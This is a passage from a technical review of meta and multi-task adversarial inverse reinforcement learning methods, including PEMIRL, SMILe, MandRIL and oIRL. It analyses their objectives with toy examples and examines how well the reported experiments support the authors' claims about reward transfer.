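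The four methods performed similarly on ordinary locomotion tasks. EAIRL scored 3616 on Hopper, against 3605 for GAIL and 3631 for SEAIRL. On Walker, a two-legged robot, EAIRL had the highest average, 7339, while GAIL averaged 7128 with a standard deviation of 711. The differences were larger when a robot arm had to pick up a block and carry it to a goal, with the starting position and the goal changing at random. EAIRL succeeded 82% of the time on this task, compared with 46% for GAIL, 73% for DIGAIL and 97% for SEAIRL. On MT10, a set of ten manipulation tasks, EAIRL's success rate fell to 43%, close to DIGAIL's 46% and far below SEAIRL's 82%.

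These results suggest that EAIRL's policy handles random starting positions better than GAIL's does, but struggles when the demonstrations mix several tasks. They are weaker evidence about the reward. Yoo and Seo did not include AIRL, so the comparison can't isolate the contribution of empowerment. Their transfer test comes closest to testing the original claim. In it, methods trained on five manipulation scenarios had to adapt to five new ones. They report that EAIRL generalized to several of the new scenarios but that its overall performance fell. SEAIRL succeeded in 98% of episodes and GAIL in 20%.

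Other papers have mostly repeated the 2018 result without testing it. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) cites EAIRL's success at transfer in its review of earlier methods but does not use EAIRL as a baseline in its own maze and ant experiments.

Researchers still actively study empowerment, usually as a reward in its own right. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents it as a way to encourage exploration and skill discovery. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) compares its method with four others, three of which estimate the information between a single action and a later state under whatever policy collected the data. Φ estimates a similar quantity in EAIRL, except that in these three methods the later state can be many steps away. The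 paper's own method measures the information between a whole skill and the state it leads to.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* moves furthest from EAIRL's idea. It studies how a robot can help a person whose goal is unknown, a problem for which inverse reinforcement learning is a standard tool. Instead of inferring a reward, the robot acts to increase the influence the person's actions have on the future. This worked better than earlier methods on synthetic benchmarks and scaled to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

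## Inferring the reward of a new task from one demonstration: PEMIRL

AIRL and EAIRL assume that every demonstration comes from an expert with the same reward, but real datasets often mix demonstrations with different rewards. For example, a robot arm may have pushed a mug to a hundred different places without anyone recording where each demonstrator wanted it to go.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) adapts AIRL to learn from unlabelled demonstrations of related tasks. Once trained, its method, probabilistic embeddings for meta-inverse reinforcement learning (PEMIRL), can infer the reward of a new task from a single demonstration. "Meta" refers to meta-learning, which uses experience of many related tasks to make learning the next one faster.

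PEMIRL's rewards did well on AIRL's maze and ant tests, where every baseline failed, but the baselines had little chance of succeeding. The term that ties PEMIRL's reward to the task can also distort that reward.

### One pile of demonstrations, many rewards

PEMIRL represents the task behind each demonstration with a hidden context variable m. In a maze, m could be the position of the goal. The true reward r*(s, a, m) and the expert's policy π_E(a|s, m) both depend on m. All tasks have the same states, actions, starting conditions and dynamics.

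For each demonstration, a task m is drawn from a prior distribution p(m), and an expert performs it, producing a trajectory τ of states and actions. The learner receives only τ, without m, p(m), the dynamics or any record of which demonstrations share a task. Earlier meta-IRL methods needed demonstrations grouped by task, or had worked only in problems with few enough states to list.

PEMIRL has to use these trajectories to learn an inference model q(m|τ), which estimates the task from a demonstration, and a reward f(s, a, m). It succeeds if the reward for the task inferred from a new demonstration has the same optimal policies as the demonstrator's true reward.

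The two-door problem shows why ordinary AIRL can't do this. Suppose half of the experts get a reward of 1 in room y and the other half get it in room x. The first group takes door R with probability 0.731 and the second group takes it with probability 0.269, so each door appears half the time in the pooled data. AIRL's equilibrium is f = log 0.5 for both doors, which gives g(x) = g(y). A new policy trained on this reward picks a door at random and earns 0.5 on average, whichever room has the reward.

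More data would not help, because the learned reward correctly describes the average expert. If four fifths of the experts wanted y, g would favour y by about 0.57, even after a demonstration by someone who wanted x.

### Adding the task to AIRL

PEMIRL gives each part of AIRL the task, m, as an extra input. The policy becomes π(a|s, m), and the classifier keeps AIRL's formula but uses f(s, a, m) and π(a|s, m).

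Although the main equations write the reward as a function of the action, the appendix gives the form that Yu and colleagues used in their experiments:

f(s, a, s′, m) = g(s, m) + γh(s′, m) − h(s, m).

The reward network g takes the state and the task as inputs, but not the action. PEMIRL is therefore state-only AIRL with a task input, and like state-only AIRL, it cannot learn a reward that penalizes effort.

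If m were always the true task, this would solve the two-door problem. The function g would assign y a reward 1 higher than x for the experts who want y, and x a reward 1 higher than y for the others. Both rewards would remain correct if the doors were swapped.

But the meaning of m is not specified in advance. Suppose q ignores the demonstration and assigns m by a coin toss. Then half of the demonstrations with each label go through each door, so a policy and a reward that also ignore m fit the data perfectly. The classifier outputs one half everywhere, and the result is pooled AIRL again.

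This can only happen if q is uninformative. If q partly identifies the task but the policy ignores m, the expert data labelled y will include more trips through R than the policy's data with the same label. The classifier can use that difference, which forces the policy to use m as well. A reviewer made a similar argument in the comments that NeurIPS (2019) published alongside the paper. The reviewer asked whether PEMIRL needed a separate term to make the reward depend on m, or whether one could train q through the classifier and the policy instead.

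### The objective

Yu and colleagues chose to add a term. They maximize the mutual information between the task and the trajectories that the learned reward produces. Write p_f(τ|m) for the maximum-entropy distribution over trajectories under the reward f, and p_E(τ|m) for the experts' distribution. The mutual information is

I(m; τ) = E[log p_f(m|τ) − log p(m)],

where p_f(m|τ) is the probability of each task given a trajectory, calculated from p_f(τ|m) and the prior. A reward that ignores m gives the same trajectories for every task, so its mutual information is zero.

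Maximizing I alone would favour any reward that makes the tasks look different, whatever the experts did. The paper therefore adds two constraints, which it calls desiderata:

1. For every task, the trajectories that the reward produces should have the same distribution as the experts' trajectories. In symbols, the average KL divergence from p_E(τ|m) to p_f(τ|m) should be zero. This is maximum-entropy IRL applied to each task.
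2. The inference model should agree with the posterior that the reward implies, so the average KL divergence from p_f(m|τ) to q(m|τ) should be zero. Otherwise q could misread a new demonstration.

Attaching weights α and β to the constraints turns the problem into a single expression to minimize:

−I(m; τ) + α E[KL(p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_f(τ|m))] + β E[KL(p_f(m|τ) ‖ q(m|τ))].

The posterior p_f(m|τ) is unknown, but it appears in the first term and the last with opposite signs. If β is 1, it cancels. Setting α to 1 as well and dropping the entropy of the prior as a constant leaves the objective

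maximize −E[KL(p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_f(τ|m))] + L_info, where L_info = E[log q(m|τ)].

In L_info, m is sampled from the prior and τ from p_f(τ|m). Mohamed and Rezende used the same technique to estimate empowerment, except that here the network predicts the task from a trajectory instead of the action from a transition.

In the experiments, Yu and colleagues multiplied L_info by 0.1. They describe this as changing β, but the unknown posterior cancels only when β is 1. Multiplying L_info by 0.1 is equivalent to keeping β at 1 and raising α to 10, which gives fitting the experts ten times as much weight as before.

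Fixing the weights also turns the two conditions from constraints into penalties. Constraints would require the reward to reproduce the experts' behaviour exactly for each m, and the mutual information could only influence what m stands for. With penalties, the algorithm can fit the experts somewhat less closely if that increases the mutual information.

### Estimating the gradients

Both parts of the objective involve p_f(τ|m), whose normalizer is as hard to compute as Z in ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. AIRL's adversarial training of a classifier and a policy avoids this computation for the first part. The second part, L_info, requires trajectories sampled from p_f(τ|m), and the paper proves two lemmas about how to use the policy's trajectories instead.

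Under deterministic dynamics, a policy trained to optimality on log D − log(1 − D) produces trajectories with exactly the distribution p_f(τ|m) (Lemma 1), because this expression equals f − log π, as in AIRL. When transitions are random, p_f gives too much weight to lucky outcomes, as in Gleave and Toyer's shortcut example.

With these samples, updating q is ordinary supervised learning. The algorithm runs the policy with a known m and trains q to recover m from the trajectory. Updating the reward is harder, because L_info depends on f through the distribution from which the trajectories come. If we simply average log q over recorded trajectories, f doesn't appear in the result, so there is nothing to differentiate. Lemma 2 gives a usable form of the gradient:

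∇L_info = E[log q(m|τ) · (G(τ) − E[G(τ′)])].

Here G(τ) is the gradient of f summed along the trajectory, and τ′ is another trajectory for the same m. A step in this direction raises the reward of trajectories from which the task is easier to infer than average and lowers the reward of the others. The estimate is unbiased if the policy is optimal for the current reward, but during training this is at best approximately true.

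The learner doesn't know the prior p(m), so PEMIRL picks a random demonstration τ and draws m from q(m|τ) instead. Yu and colleagues note that this approximates the true prior once the reward and q are optimal.

In each round of meta-training, the algorithm

1. draws two batches of demonstrations and infers an m for each demonstration;
2. runs the policy with the values of m from the first batch, keeping m fixed within an episode;
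3. updates q to guess those values better from the policy's trajectories;
4. updates f with the gradient from Lemma 2;
5. updates f again by training the classifier to separate the policy's data from the second batch of demonstrations;
6. improves the policy with TRPO.

The printed algorithm trains the policy on log D alone, although Lemma 1 and the rest of the paper use log D − log(1 − D).

In meta-testing, PEMIRL infers m̂ from one demonstration of a new task. One can then test the reward f(s, a, m̂) by re-optimizing a policy with it. One can also measure one-shot imitation by running the existing policy π(a|s, m̂) without further training.

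### What the information term does to the reward

The two-door problem shows how the two parts of the objective interact. Assume that the two groups of experts are equally common, q and the policy are always optimal, and m is the true task. Let d be the learned preference for an expert's favourite room over the other. The true value is 1.

With a preference of d, the policy takes the favourite door with probability σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The best q, having seen which door the policy took, assigns the same probability σ(d) to the matching task. If L_info has weight w, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

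σ(d) − 0.731 = w · d · σ(d) · (1 − σ(d)).

Without the information term (w = 0), d is 1, the correct value. With w = 1, d is about 2.38, so the learned preference is more than twice the true one. With w = 0.1, the value Yu and colleagues used, d is about 1.11. The preferred room is correct in every case.

A re-optimization test would not reveal the exaggeration. After the doors are swapped, a soft-optimal policy trained on the reward with d = 2.38 enters the correct room 91.5% of the time, compared with 73.1% for one trained on the true reward. The distorted reward scores higher because the policy trained on it chooses less randomly. The inference model q also becomes overconfident. An expert who takes R wants y with probability 0.731, but q assigns this a probability of 0.915 because it learns from the policy's trajectories rather than the experts'.

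With more than two options, the information term can change which one the learned reward ranks highest. If a third door leads to room z, and every expert values z at 1.2, their own favourite at 1 and the remaining room at 0, experts choose z 47% of the time and their favourite 39% of the time. With w = 1, the learned reward for someone in the y group ranks y above z by about 0.47, although the true reward ranks z above y by 0.2. The term lowers z's rank because a visit there reveals nothing about the task. With w = 0.1, z stays ahead by about 0.16. So the term disfavours whatever the tasks have in common, but the small weight in the experiments keeps this effect small in this example.

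These calculations fix m to the true task, but the training procedure does not. If q determines what m represents, m can encode just the door the expert took. Behaviour is then certain given m, so the best d is infinite. The reward fits every demonstration, including those in which an expert took the less valuable door by chance.

The objective also has a degenerate solution in which q gives every demonstration the same m. Log q is then zero, its maximum when m is discrete, and the learned reward is the pooled one. The mutual information is also zero, but the objective doesn't penalize this because it omits the entropy of m, which is constant if p(m) is fixed but not when the algorithm draws m from q.

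In the original two-door problem, both solutions raise the two parts of the objective to their maximum of zero, while using the true task gives at most −0.44. PEMIRL therefore needs more than its objective to give m a useful meaning. Yu and colleagues initialize q with weights trained for one-shot imitation, so m is presumably informative from the start. Longer demonstrations should also help, because a path across a maze narrows down the goal much more than one choice between two doors.

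### One-shot imitation

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL in four simulated domains. A point had to travel around a barrier to a goal, an ant had to walk forwards or backwards, one robot arm had to sweep an object to a given position, and another had to push a mug to a given position. Each domain except the ant's had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks with new goals.

They adapted existing methods as baselines because no earlier method addressed this problem in continuous environments. AIRL trained on all demonstrations together, without a context variable. Meta-IL inferred m from a demonstration and trained a policy to reproduce that demonstration. Meta-InfoGAIL added a GAIL-style classifier to Meta-IL. The table gives the average true return on test tasks over five runs, with one demonstration per task.

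| Method | Maze | Ant | Sweeper | Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.21 | 968.80 | −50.86 | −23.36 |
| PEMIRL | −7.37 | 846.18 | −74.17 | −27.16 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.66 | 871.93 | −87.06 | −27.56 |
| Meta-IL | −6.68 | 218.53 | −89.02 | −28.13 |
| AIRL, pooled tasks | −18.15 | 127.61 | −152.78 | −51.56 |
| Random policy | −51.39 | −55.65 | −259.71 | −106.88 |

PEMIRL and Meta-InfoGAIL are within about one standard deviation of each other on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, the sweeper, PEMIRL leads by 13 points, with standard deviations of 5 and 7. So Meta-InfoGAIL imitates about as well as PEMIRL even though it learns no reusable reward, just as GAIL roughly matched EAIRL. Pooled AIRL is far behind on every task, as the two-door example suggests.

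PEMIRL's policy objective combined the reward with a small bonus for assigning high probability to the experts' trajectories. The bonus sped up training.

The ant experiment provides little evidence about generalization. Its only two tasks, moving forwards and backwards, both appear in training, so a demonstration only has to show which one applies. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed this out and added that the test goals in the other domains probably resembled some of the training goals.

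### New dynamics

The reward matters more in the second experiment, which repeats AIRL's maze and ant transfer tests, each after a demonstration of a test task. The upper rows of the table show how the trained policies performed in the new conditions without further training. The next three rows show how new policies performed after TRPO trained them on each frozen reward.

| Method | Maze, barrier moved | Ant, two legs disabled |
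|---|---|---|
| Meta-IL, policy | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL, policy | −29.40 | −51.08 |
| PEMIRL, policy | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| AIRL, reward from pooled tasks | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL, classifier output as reward | −29.72 | −38.73 |
| PEMIRL, reward | −9.04 | 152.62 |
| Expert | −5.37 | 331.17 |

With PEMIRL's reward, the point learned to go around the barrier to the goal, and the disabled ant learned to turn in the demonstrated direction and walk with its two healthy legs. The most informative comparison is between PEMIRL's own policy, which scores −28.93 in the changed maze, and a policy trained there with PEMIRL's reward, which scores −9.04. The original policy and the reward come from the same training run and the same demonstration. The second policy has the advantage of further training in the new maze, but the purpose of learning a reward is to make such training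 possible.

The comparison with other rewards is much weaker. Pooled AIRL averages over all the goals, or over forward- and backward-walking ants, so its reward cannot reflect what the new demonstrator wants. Meta-InfoGAIL's classifier, like GAIL's, becomes uninformative when the policy matches the experts. A NeurIPS reviewer said that none of the baselines was properly equipped for this test, but conceded that there was little else to compare with. Another thought the imitation methods might have worked if the dynamics had also varied during training.

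The published tables lack two stronger baselines. The ant has just two tasks, so one could train AIRL on each direction separately and use the appropriate reward. In the maze, one could train AIRL on the single test demonstration, which would show how much the other tasks contribute.

On the disabled ant, PEMIRL's reward reaches 46% of the expert's score, compared with 41% for the state-only, single-task reward in Fu and colleagues' original AIRL experiments. This comparison is rough because the tasks and training differ, so it doesn't show that PEMIRL is better. It does suggest that inferring the direction from a demonstration lowered the score only slightly, and that PEMIRL shares AIRL's difficulty in matching the expert.

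PEMIRL can infer a new task's reward from one demonstration, but retraining a policy on that reward still takes millions of simulation steps. It took 5.4 million steps in the maze and 18 million on the ant, compared with 4 million and 15 million for the true reward. Meta-training took another 32 million steps in the maze and 13.8 million on the ant.

### Ablations

Yu and colleagues ran two of the ablations at the reviewers' request. In their reply, which NeurIPS published, they report that removing the information term lowers the return in the changed maze from −14.13 to −39.24.

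This shows that the algorithm needs the term, but not why. In the printed algorithm, only L_info trains q, so removing it removes q's training signal as well as the pressure on the reward to depend on m. The reviewer had proposed training q through the classifier and the policy instead, and Yu and colleagues do not say whether they did this in the ablation. The ablation's score is also well below the −29.07 of pooled AIRL, which has no context variable. If the reward had merely ignored m, the two scores should have been similar.

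The other ablation varied the number of dimensions of m. The correct number for this maze is three, according to the appendix. PEMIRL scored −10.58 with one dimension, −14.13 with three and −15.41 with five, so it beat the baselines even with the wrong number. Oddly, a single dimension worked best, perhaps because a smaller m has less capacity to record details of a demonstration other than its goal.

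On the maze with the moved barrier, the standard configuration scores −14.13 in these ablations and −9.04 in the main results, with standard deviations only slightly above 1. The paper does not explain this difference, which is larger than the effect of changing the dimension of m.

Yu and colleagues also tested PEMIRL in a maze with random transitions, where Lemma 1 doesn't apply. PEMIRL scored −17.39 and Meta-IL −30.58. The noise had a standard deviation of only 1 cm in a 60 by 100 cm maze, so the experiment is evidence that PEMIRL tolerates mild randomness, but it doesn't test gambles like Gleave and Toyer's shortcut.

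### PEMIRL in later experiments

Later work supports the idea that mixed demonstrations call for a task variable. In *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Tamboli and colleagues (2023) removed the task variable from their method, which divides long tasks into reusable skills. The average return of an ant that had to reach various goals fell from 1531 to 534, compared with 1593 for the expert. On kitchen tasks, the average return fell from 353 to 84 out of a possible 400.

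*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies PEMIRL's objective to models of very large populations, in which each agent responds to the distribution of all the others. In three simulated games, its method recovered the experts' policies more closely than two IRL methods without context variables. When applied to New York taxi records, the method raised drivers' simulated average profit by 2.3% to 3.4%, but the profit function in that simulation depended on the context variable, which favours the method. As in the 2019 experiments, the comparisons show that having a context variable helps, but they don't test PEMIRL's particular way of learning one.

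As a baseline, PEMIRL had lower returns than Chen, Tamboli and colleagues' hierarchical method on all four of their long tasks. Those tests supplied the task variable directly, so PEMIRL didn't have to infer it from a demonstration.

PEMIRL performed poorly in *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), which compared ten methods on nine navigation and manipulation tasks. The methods had between 2 and 25 demonstrations of the target task and many more of related tasks. PEMIRL succeeded in 11.0% of episodes on average, compared with 35.9% for GAIL and 26.1% for a version of AIRL whose classifier also received a demonstration of the task. It beat those two only at opening a drawer, where it succeeded in 34.2% of episodes. Liu and Zhang's own method averaged 81.2% across the nine tasks.

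Liu and Zhang attribute PEMIRL's result to how much of the fixed training budget meta-training uses. PEMIRL has to learn to perform every training task, while the other methods practise only the target task. Unlike PEMIRL, the other methods also started from a policy that already imitated the demonstrations. The experiment used Chen, Tamboli and colleagues' reimplementation of PEMIRL rather than the original code. Most importantly, it scored the policies that trained alongside the rewards, so it shows that PEMIRL is an inefficient way to learn one task but doesn't establish how good its rewards are. Liu and Zhang's method would not be a substitute in a re-optimization test, since they say its reward cannot train a new policy from scratch.

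The 2019 transfer results should be easiest to reproduce for the maze. Yu and colleagues released code with a pretrained model and instructions for collecting demonstrations in the maze, learning the reward and retraining under new dynamics, but the instructions include no commands for the ant.

*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) ran the original implementation on Arctic shipping data and tested its frozen rewards by training new agents on them. The rewards transferred poorly. Their magnitude had grown without limit during training, to the order of 1,000, and the variance of the inference model's output had collapsed. The classifier's loss briefly became infinite in one of the three runs. The policy predicted the experts' individual decisions about as well as simple imitation of the pooled data, with an average log-likelihood of −1.288 against −1.26. Across the study, the implementation and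 objective affected every measure much more than the context variable did.

The two-door calculation predicts runaway rewards when m can record the expert's choices, and without the entropy term the inference model can collapse. Other causes are possible, however. The original code targets continuous control with fixed-length trajectories, so it may be poorly suited to shipping data.

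## Other multi-task versions: SMILe, gradient-based meta-learning and options

One of PEMIRL's reviewers asked whether the method needed a separate information term or could learn to distinguish tasks from the classifier alone. Scalable meta-inverse reinforcement learning (SMILe; Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, 2019) uses only the classifier. It imitates experts well on new tasks from as little as one demonstration, but it does not produce a reward that could reliably train another policy.

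Other groups learned an initial reward that can be adjusted with a few demonstrations, or divided behaviour into reusable skills. Few of them tested whether the learned reward transfers. The best early evidence that it can transfer comes from a method that requires the environment's dynamics to be known.

### How SMILe works

SMILe receives a context for each task. In the experiments, the context is one or more expert trajectories, although the paper suggests that written instructions or a picture of the goal could also work. An encoder network turns the context into a vector m, which plays the same role as PEMIRL's task variable. The classifier D(s, a, m) and the policy π(a|s, m) both take m as input.

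Unlike PEMIRL, SMILe needs demonstrations grouped by task. In each round, the algorithm

1. draws some training tasks and a context for each, runs the policy, and adds the trajectories to a replay buffer (a store of past data) for each task;
2. trains the classifier and the encoder together to separate each task's expert data from the data in its buffer;
3. trains the policy on the reward log D − log(1 − D), without changing the encoder.

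The algorithm alternates between the last two steps several times before it collects new trajectories.

The encoder learns to identify the task because this helps the classifier distinguish the experts from a policy that doesn't use m. As in PEMIRL, the policy then has to use m too. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues train the encoder through the classifier because the classifier receives both expert and policy data, whereas the policy would have to learn what matters in a demonstration from its reward alone.

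AIRL needs fresh trajectories after every policy update, which takes a lot of computation with dozens of tasks. SMILe saves much of this computation by reusing old data from its buffers to train the policy with soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy algorithm that can learn from such data. The objective strictly requires importance weights to correct for the difference between the current policy and the policies that collected the data. These weights are hard to estimate, so SMILe omits them, as Kostrikov and colleagues had already done successfully.

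### What SMILe's classifier estimates

AIRL builds π into its classifier so that f still contains a reward at equilibrium. SMILe's paper describes an ordinary classifier without this structure. For a given context, the best such classifier gives

log D − log(1 − D) = log(ρ_E/ρ_B),

where ρ_B is the distribution of state-action pairs in the buffer. If the buffer contained only the current policy's data, this reward would be zero everywhere once the policy matched the expert, as in GAIL. Because the buffer also contains data from earlier policies, some reward remains, but its size depends on the history of training.

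In the two-door problem, suppose the expert wants y, and half of the buffer comes from a random policy and half from one that matches the expert. Door R then accounts for 61.6% of the choices in the buffer and 73.1% of the expert's. The reward is 0.172 for taking R and −0.357 for taking L, and the room behind each door gets the same reward as the door. These rewards shrink towards zero as more data from the matching policy enters the buffer. If we freeze the rewards learned with this half-and-half buffer and swap the doors, each route earns 0.172 − 0.357, so a new policy chooses at random.

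SMILe also has a version for demonstrations without actions, in which the classifier takes s and s′ as input. This version would do better here because its reward depends on the room the agent enters. After the swap, the total reward would still be 1.06 higher for the route to y, but this difference also shrinks as the buffer fills with good imitations.

Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues acknowledge that recent adversarial methods recover only the policy and would more accurately be called imitation learning. In their view, the defining feature of maximum-entropy IRL is that the policy matches the expert's distribution of states and actions, an idea they developed further in f-MAX.

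### SMILe's experiments

The main baseline, Meta-BC, uses the same encoder and policy networks as SMILe but trains them by behavioural cloning, or supervised learning of the expert's actions. Meta-DAgger also requires an expert to provide the correct action in states the policy reaches during training. Unlike SMILe, it therefore needs access to an expert throughout training.

In the first experiment, a HalfCheetah had to run at the speed shown in a demonstration. The training speeds ranged from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and the test speeds lay halfway between them. The table gives the average error in speed, so lower is better.

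| Training demonstrations per task | Meta-BC | SMILe | SMILe, no expert actions | Meta-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, every 20th step | 0.931 | 0.181 | 0.186 | – |
| 16, every 20th step | 0.643 | 0.125 | 0.113 | – |
| 64, every 20th step | 0.468 | 0.102 | 0.121 | – |
| 64, every step | 0.340 | 0.118 | 0.138 | 0.082 |

SMILe's error with the smallest data set is about half of Meta-BC's error with the largest, which contains 320 times as much data. Meta-DAgger does best, but it queries the expert many more times.

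In the second experiment, an ant had to walk to a point on a circle. SMILe trained on 32 goals and, after one demonstration, got close to most of the 16 test goals that lay between them. Meta-BC barely got close to most of the test goals, and Meta-DAgger did about as well as SMILe.

The third used a Walker whose dynamics varied between tasks, with 50 versions for training and 25 for testing. SMILe had an average return of 3107, or 3159 without expert actions, compared with 2404 for Meta-DAgger and 1290 for Meta-BC. SMILe had trained on many versions of the robot, and for each new version it received a demonstration by an expert trained on that version, so this was not really a transfer test.

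In the last experiment, an ant had to infer a classification rule from one to eight demonstrations and give its answer by walking to one of two targets. SMILe succeeded 68% of the time and Meta-BC 50%, which is no better than guessing. Meta-DAgger succeeded 67% of the time but reached neither target in 14% of episodes.

None of the four experiments trains a new policy on a frozen reward, so they all measure imitation performance. In the published NeurIPS (2019) reviews, one reviewer described the method as "AIRL with conditioning", called behavioural cloning a rather weak baseline, and asked for tests beyond interpolation between training tasks. Another wanted a comparison with existing meta-IRL methods. The final paper includes Meta-DAgger but no competing meta-IRL method.

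### Learning where to start

SMILe and PEMIRL use a network to turn a demonstration into a task variable. Gradient-based meta-learning instead uses the training tasks to find good initial weights for the reward network, then adjusts them by gradient descent on the new demonstrations. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to maximum-entropy IRL in a method called MandRIL.

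Let θ be the starting parameters of the reward network, and let L_m be the negative log-probability of the demonstrations of task m under the maximum-entropy model. One gradient step of size α on a few demonstrations gives

θ_m = θ − α∇L_m(θ).

Meta-training chooses θ to minimize the sum of L_m(θ_m) over the training tasks, with each loss evaluated on other demonstrations of the same task. The starting reward can be wrong for every task, as long as a small adjustment for each task makes it right.

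Suppose again that half of the experts in the two-door problem want x and half want y, and start from the pooled reward, g(x) = g(y), which was useless on its own for a new demonstrator. After one demonstration through R, a gradient step makes g(y) − g(x) equal to α. The α that gives the best prediction of the same expert's next choice is about 0.43. This is well below the true difference of 1 because experts who want x also take R 27% of the time, so a single trip is weak evidence. With more demonstrations and more steps, the difference can approach 1.

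Ordinary pre-training on the pooled data would find the same starting point in this tiny problem. With a neural network, it would generally find a different one, because a network that fits the average task well may be hard to adapt.

MandRIL's main limitation is the amount of computation its gradient requires. The gradient depends on the optimal policy for the current reward, and meta-training must also differentiate through this dependence, which means computing how the states the optimal policy visits change with the reward. Xu and colleagues do this with dynamic programming, so they need known dynamics and few enough states to enumerate.

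Xu and colleagues first tested MandRIL on SpriteWorld, a navigation domain in which the reward network sees an aerial image. Each task has a goal object, two objects to avoid and a preference for some kinds of terrain. To test transfer, they adapted the reward to demonstrations in one layout, rearranged the objects, computed the optimal policy for the learned reward, and compared that policy's value with the best possible. MandRIL outperformed the other methods when there were few demonstrations, even with objects that never appeared in training. Learning the reward from scratch caught up at about 20 demonstrations, while pre-training on the average of all tasks gave worse results than starting from scratch.

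The second domain used first-person images of simulated houses. The agent had to go to an object or room, or pick up an object and take it somewhere. The table gives the success rate (%) of the optimal policy for each reward learned from five demonstrations.

| Method | Pick up and move, training houses | Navigate, training houses | Pick up and move, new houses | Navigate, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
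| Behavioural cloning | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| IRL, pre-trained on the average task | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| IRL from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |

MandRIL beats IRL from scratch by 8 to 10 points on the harder task and by 1 to 3 points on navigation. The paper also reports overall success rates of 77.3% and 82.6% for MandRIL, but these are too high to be consistent with the per-task results in its table. Weighting those results by the task mix that the other rows imply gives about 72% and 80%.

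The algorithm computes the optimal policy directly, so a low score in either domain reflects a fault in the reward rather than a failure of reinforcement learning to optimize it. In AIRL's ant experiments, a low score could have had either cause.

### Meta-learning with AIRL itself

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked on the same problem at the same time. Their first method gives each task its own reward parameters θ_m and adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ_m − θ̄‖², which pulls θ_m towards the average θ̄ over all tasks.

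The experiment used a 9 × 9 grid with three tasks that differed only in the value of gold and silver. The algorithm received 1,000 trajectories for each of two tasks and between 1 and 100 for the third. With two trajectories of the third task, it learned a reward whose optimal policy was nearly perfect in all five runs. Ordinary IRL needed at least 50 trajectories even in its best run. The test re-optimizes a policy for the learned reward, but in the same grid, so it doesn't measure transfer.

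Their second method, meta-AIRL, replaces exact planning with AIRL so that it can handle continuous states and unknown dynamics. It uses Reptile, a cheaper relative of the technique in MandRIL that needs no second derivatives. The algorithm runs N steps of AIRL on one task, starting from θ and ending at θ_N, and then moves the starting point part of the way there:

θ ← θ + α(θ_N − θ).

AIRL also needs a policy, and a policy trained for one task is a poor starting point for another. Gleave and Habryka tried both starting each new task with a random policy and keeping a separate policy for each task.

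The test task placed a car in a valley between two hills, each with a flag on top. Reaching the correct flag gave a reward of 100, and reaching the other gave −100. When the correct flag was always on the same side, plain AIRL solved the task from a few demonstrations, leaving meta-learning little to improve. When the side varied between episodes, AIRL was unreliable even with 100 demonstrations, and meta-AIRL failed too. Gleave and Habryka suspect that AIRL struggles when the expert has two distinct good routes, much as generative adversarial networks can end up producing only one kind of output.

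They also trained new policies on the learned rewards, but this failed from most random starting points, even when AIRL's own policy performed well. They describe the reward as overfitted to the policy trained alongside it, a problem Fu and colleagues had also encountered. Their graphs show the best of five runs, so typical results were presumably worse. The experiment is small, but it distinguishes imitation from learning a stationary reward more directly than anything in the SMILe paper.

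Gleave and Habryka suggested meta-learning the policy along with the reward. *Meta-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making Tasks* (Wang, Li and Chan, 2021) did this for simulated lane changes by applying the Reptile update to both networks. The agent chooses a gap in the traffic and decides when to move into it. It trained on 3,000 demonstrations each of conservative and neutral driving, then adapted to aggressive driving.

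With about ten aggressive demonstrations, the adapted policy succeeded more often than AIRL from scratch or a policy pre-trained on both styles. It also drove more like the expert, with a distance of 0.08 between their top-speed distributions, compared with 0.18 for the pre-trained policy and 0.27 for AIRL from scratch. Wang and colleagues also report higher total rewards, but they compute these from the learned classifier, so the totals can't be used to check whether the reward is correct. The useful evidence is about imitation, including mild extrapolation, since aggressive driving lies outside the two training styles.

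### Dividing behaviour into options

A single policy can perform poorly on a long task with several stages. An option is a policy for one stage together with a rule for when to stop, and a higher-level policy chooses which option to run next. *oIRL* (Venuto, Precup and colleagues, 2020) gives each option its own AIRL classifier and state-only reward g_ω(s), where ω labels the option.

According to the paper's analysis, each of these rewards converges to r* plus a constant c_ω. If so, every option learns the same reward up to a constant, and the options divide up only the behaviour. In ordinary AIRL, adding a constant to the reward everywhere is harmless when episodes have a fixed length. In oIRL, however, an option with a larger constant earns more at every step, which gives the higher-level policy an incentive to choose it that is unrelated to the task. The paper's error bound grows with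 the largest constant.

The experiments change the ant's body or move the opening in a maze. The table gives average returns in the changed environments.

| Method | Ant, legs doubled in length | Ant, one leg shortened | Lava crossing, gap moved | Maze, blockade moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −11.6 | 134.3 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| oIRL, two options | 4.7 | 122.6 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| oIRL, four options | −1.7 | 167.1 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
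| Policy trained on the true reward | 142.9 | 335.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

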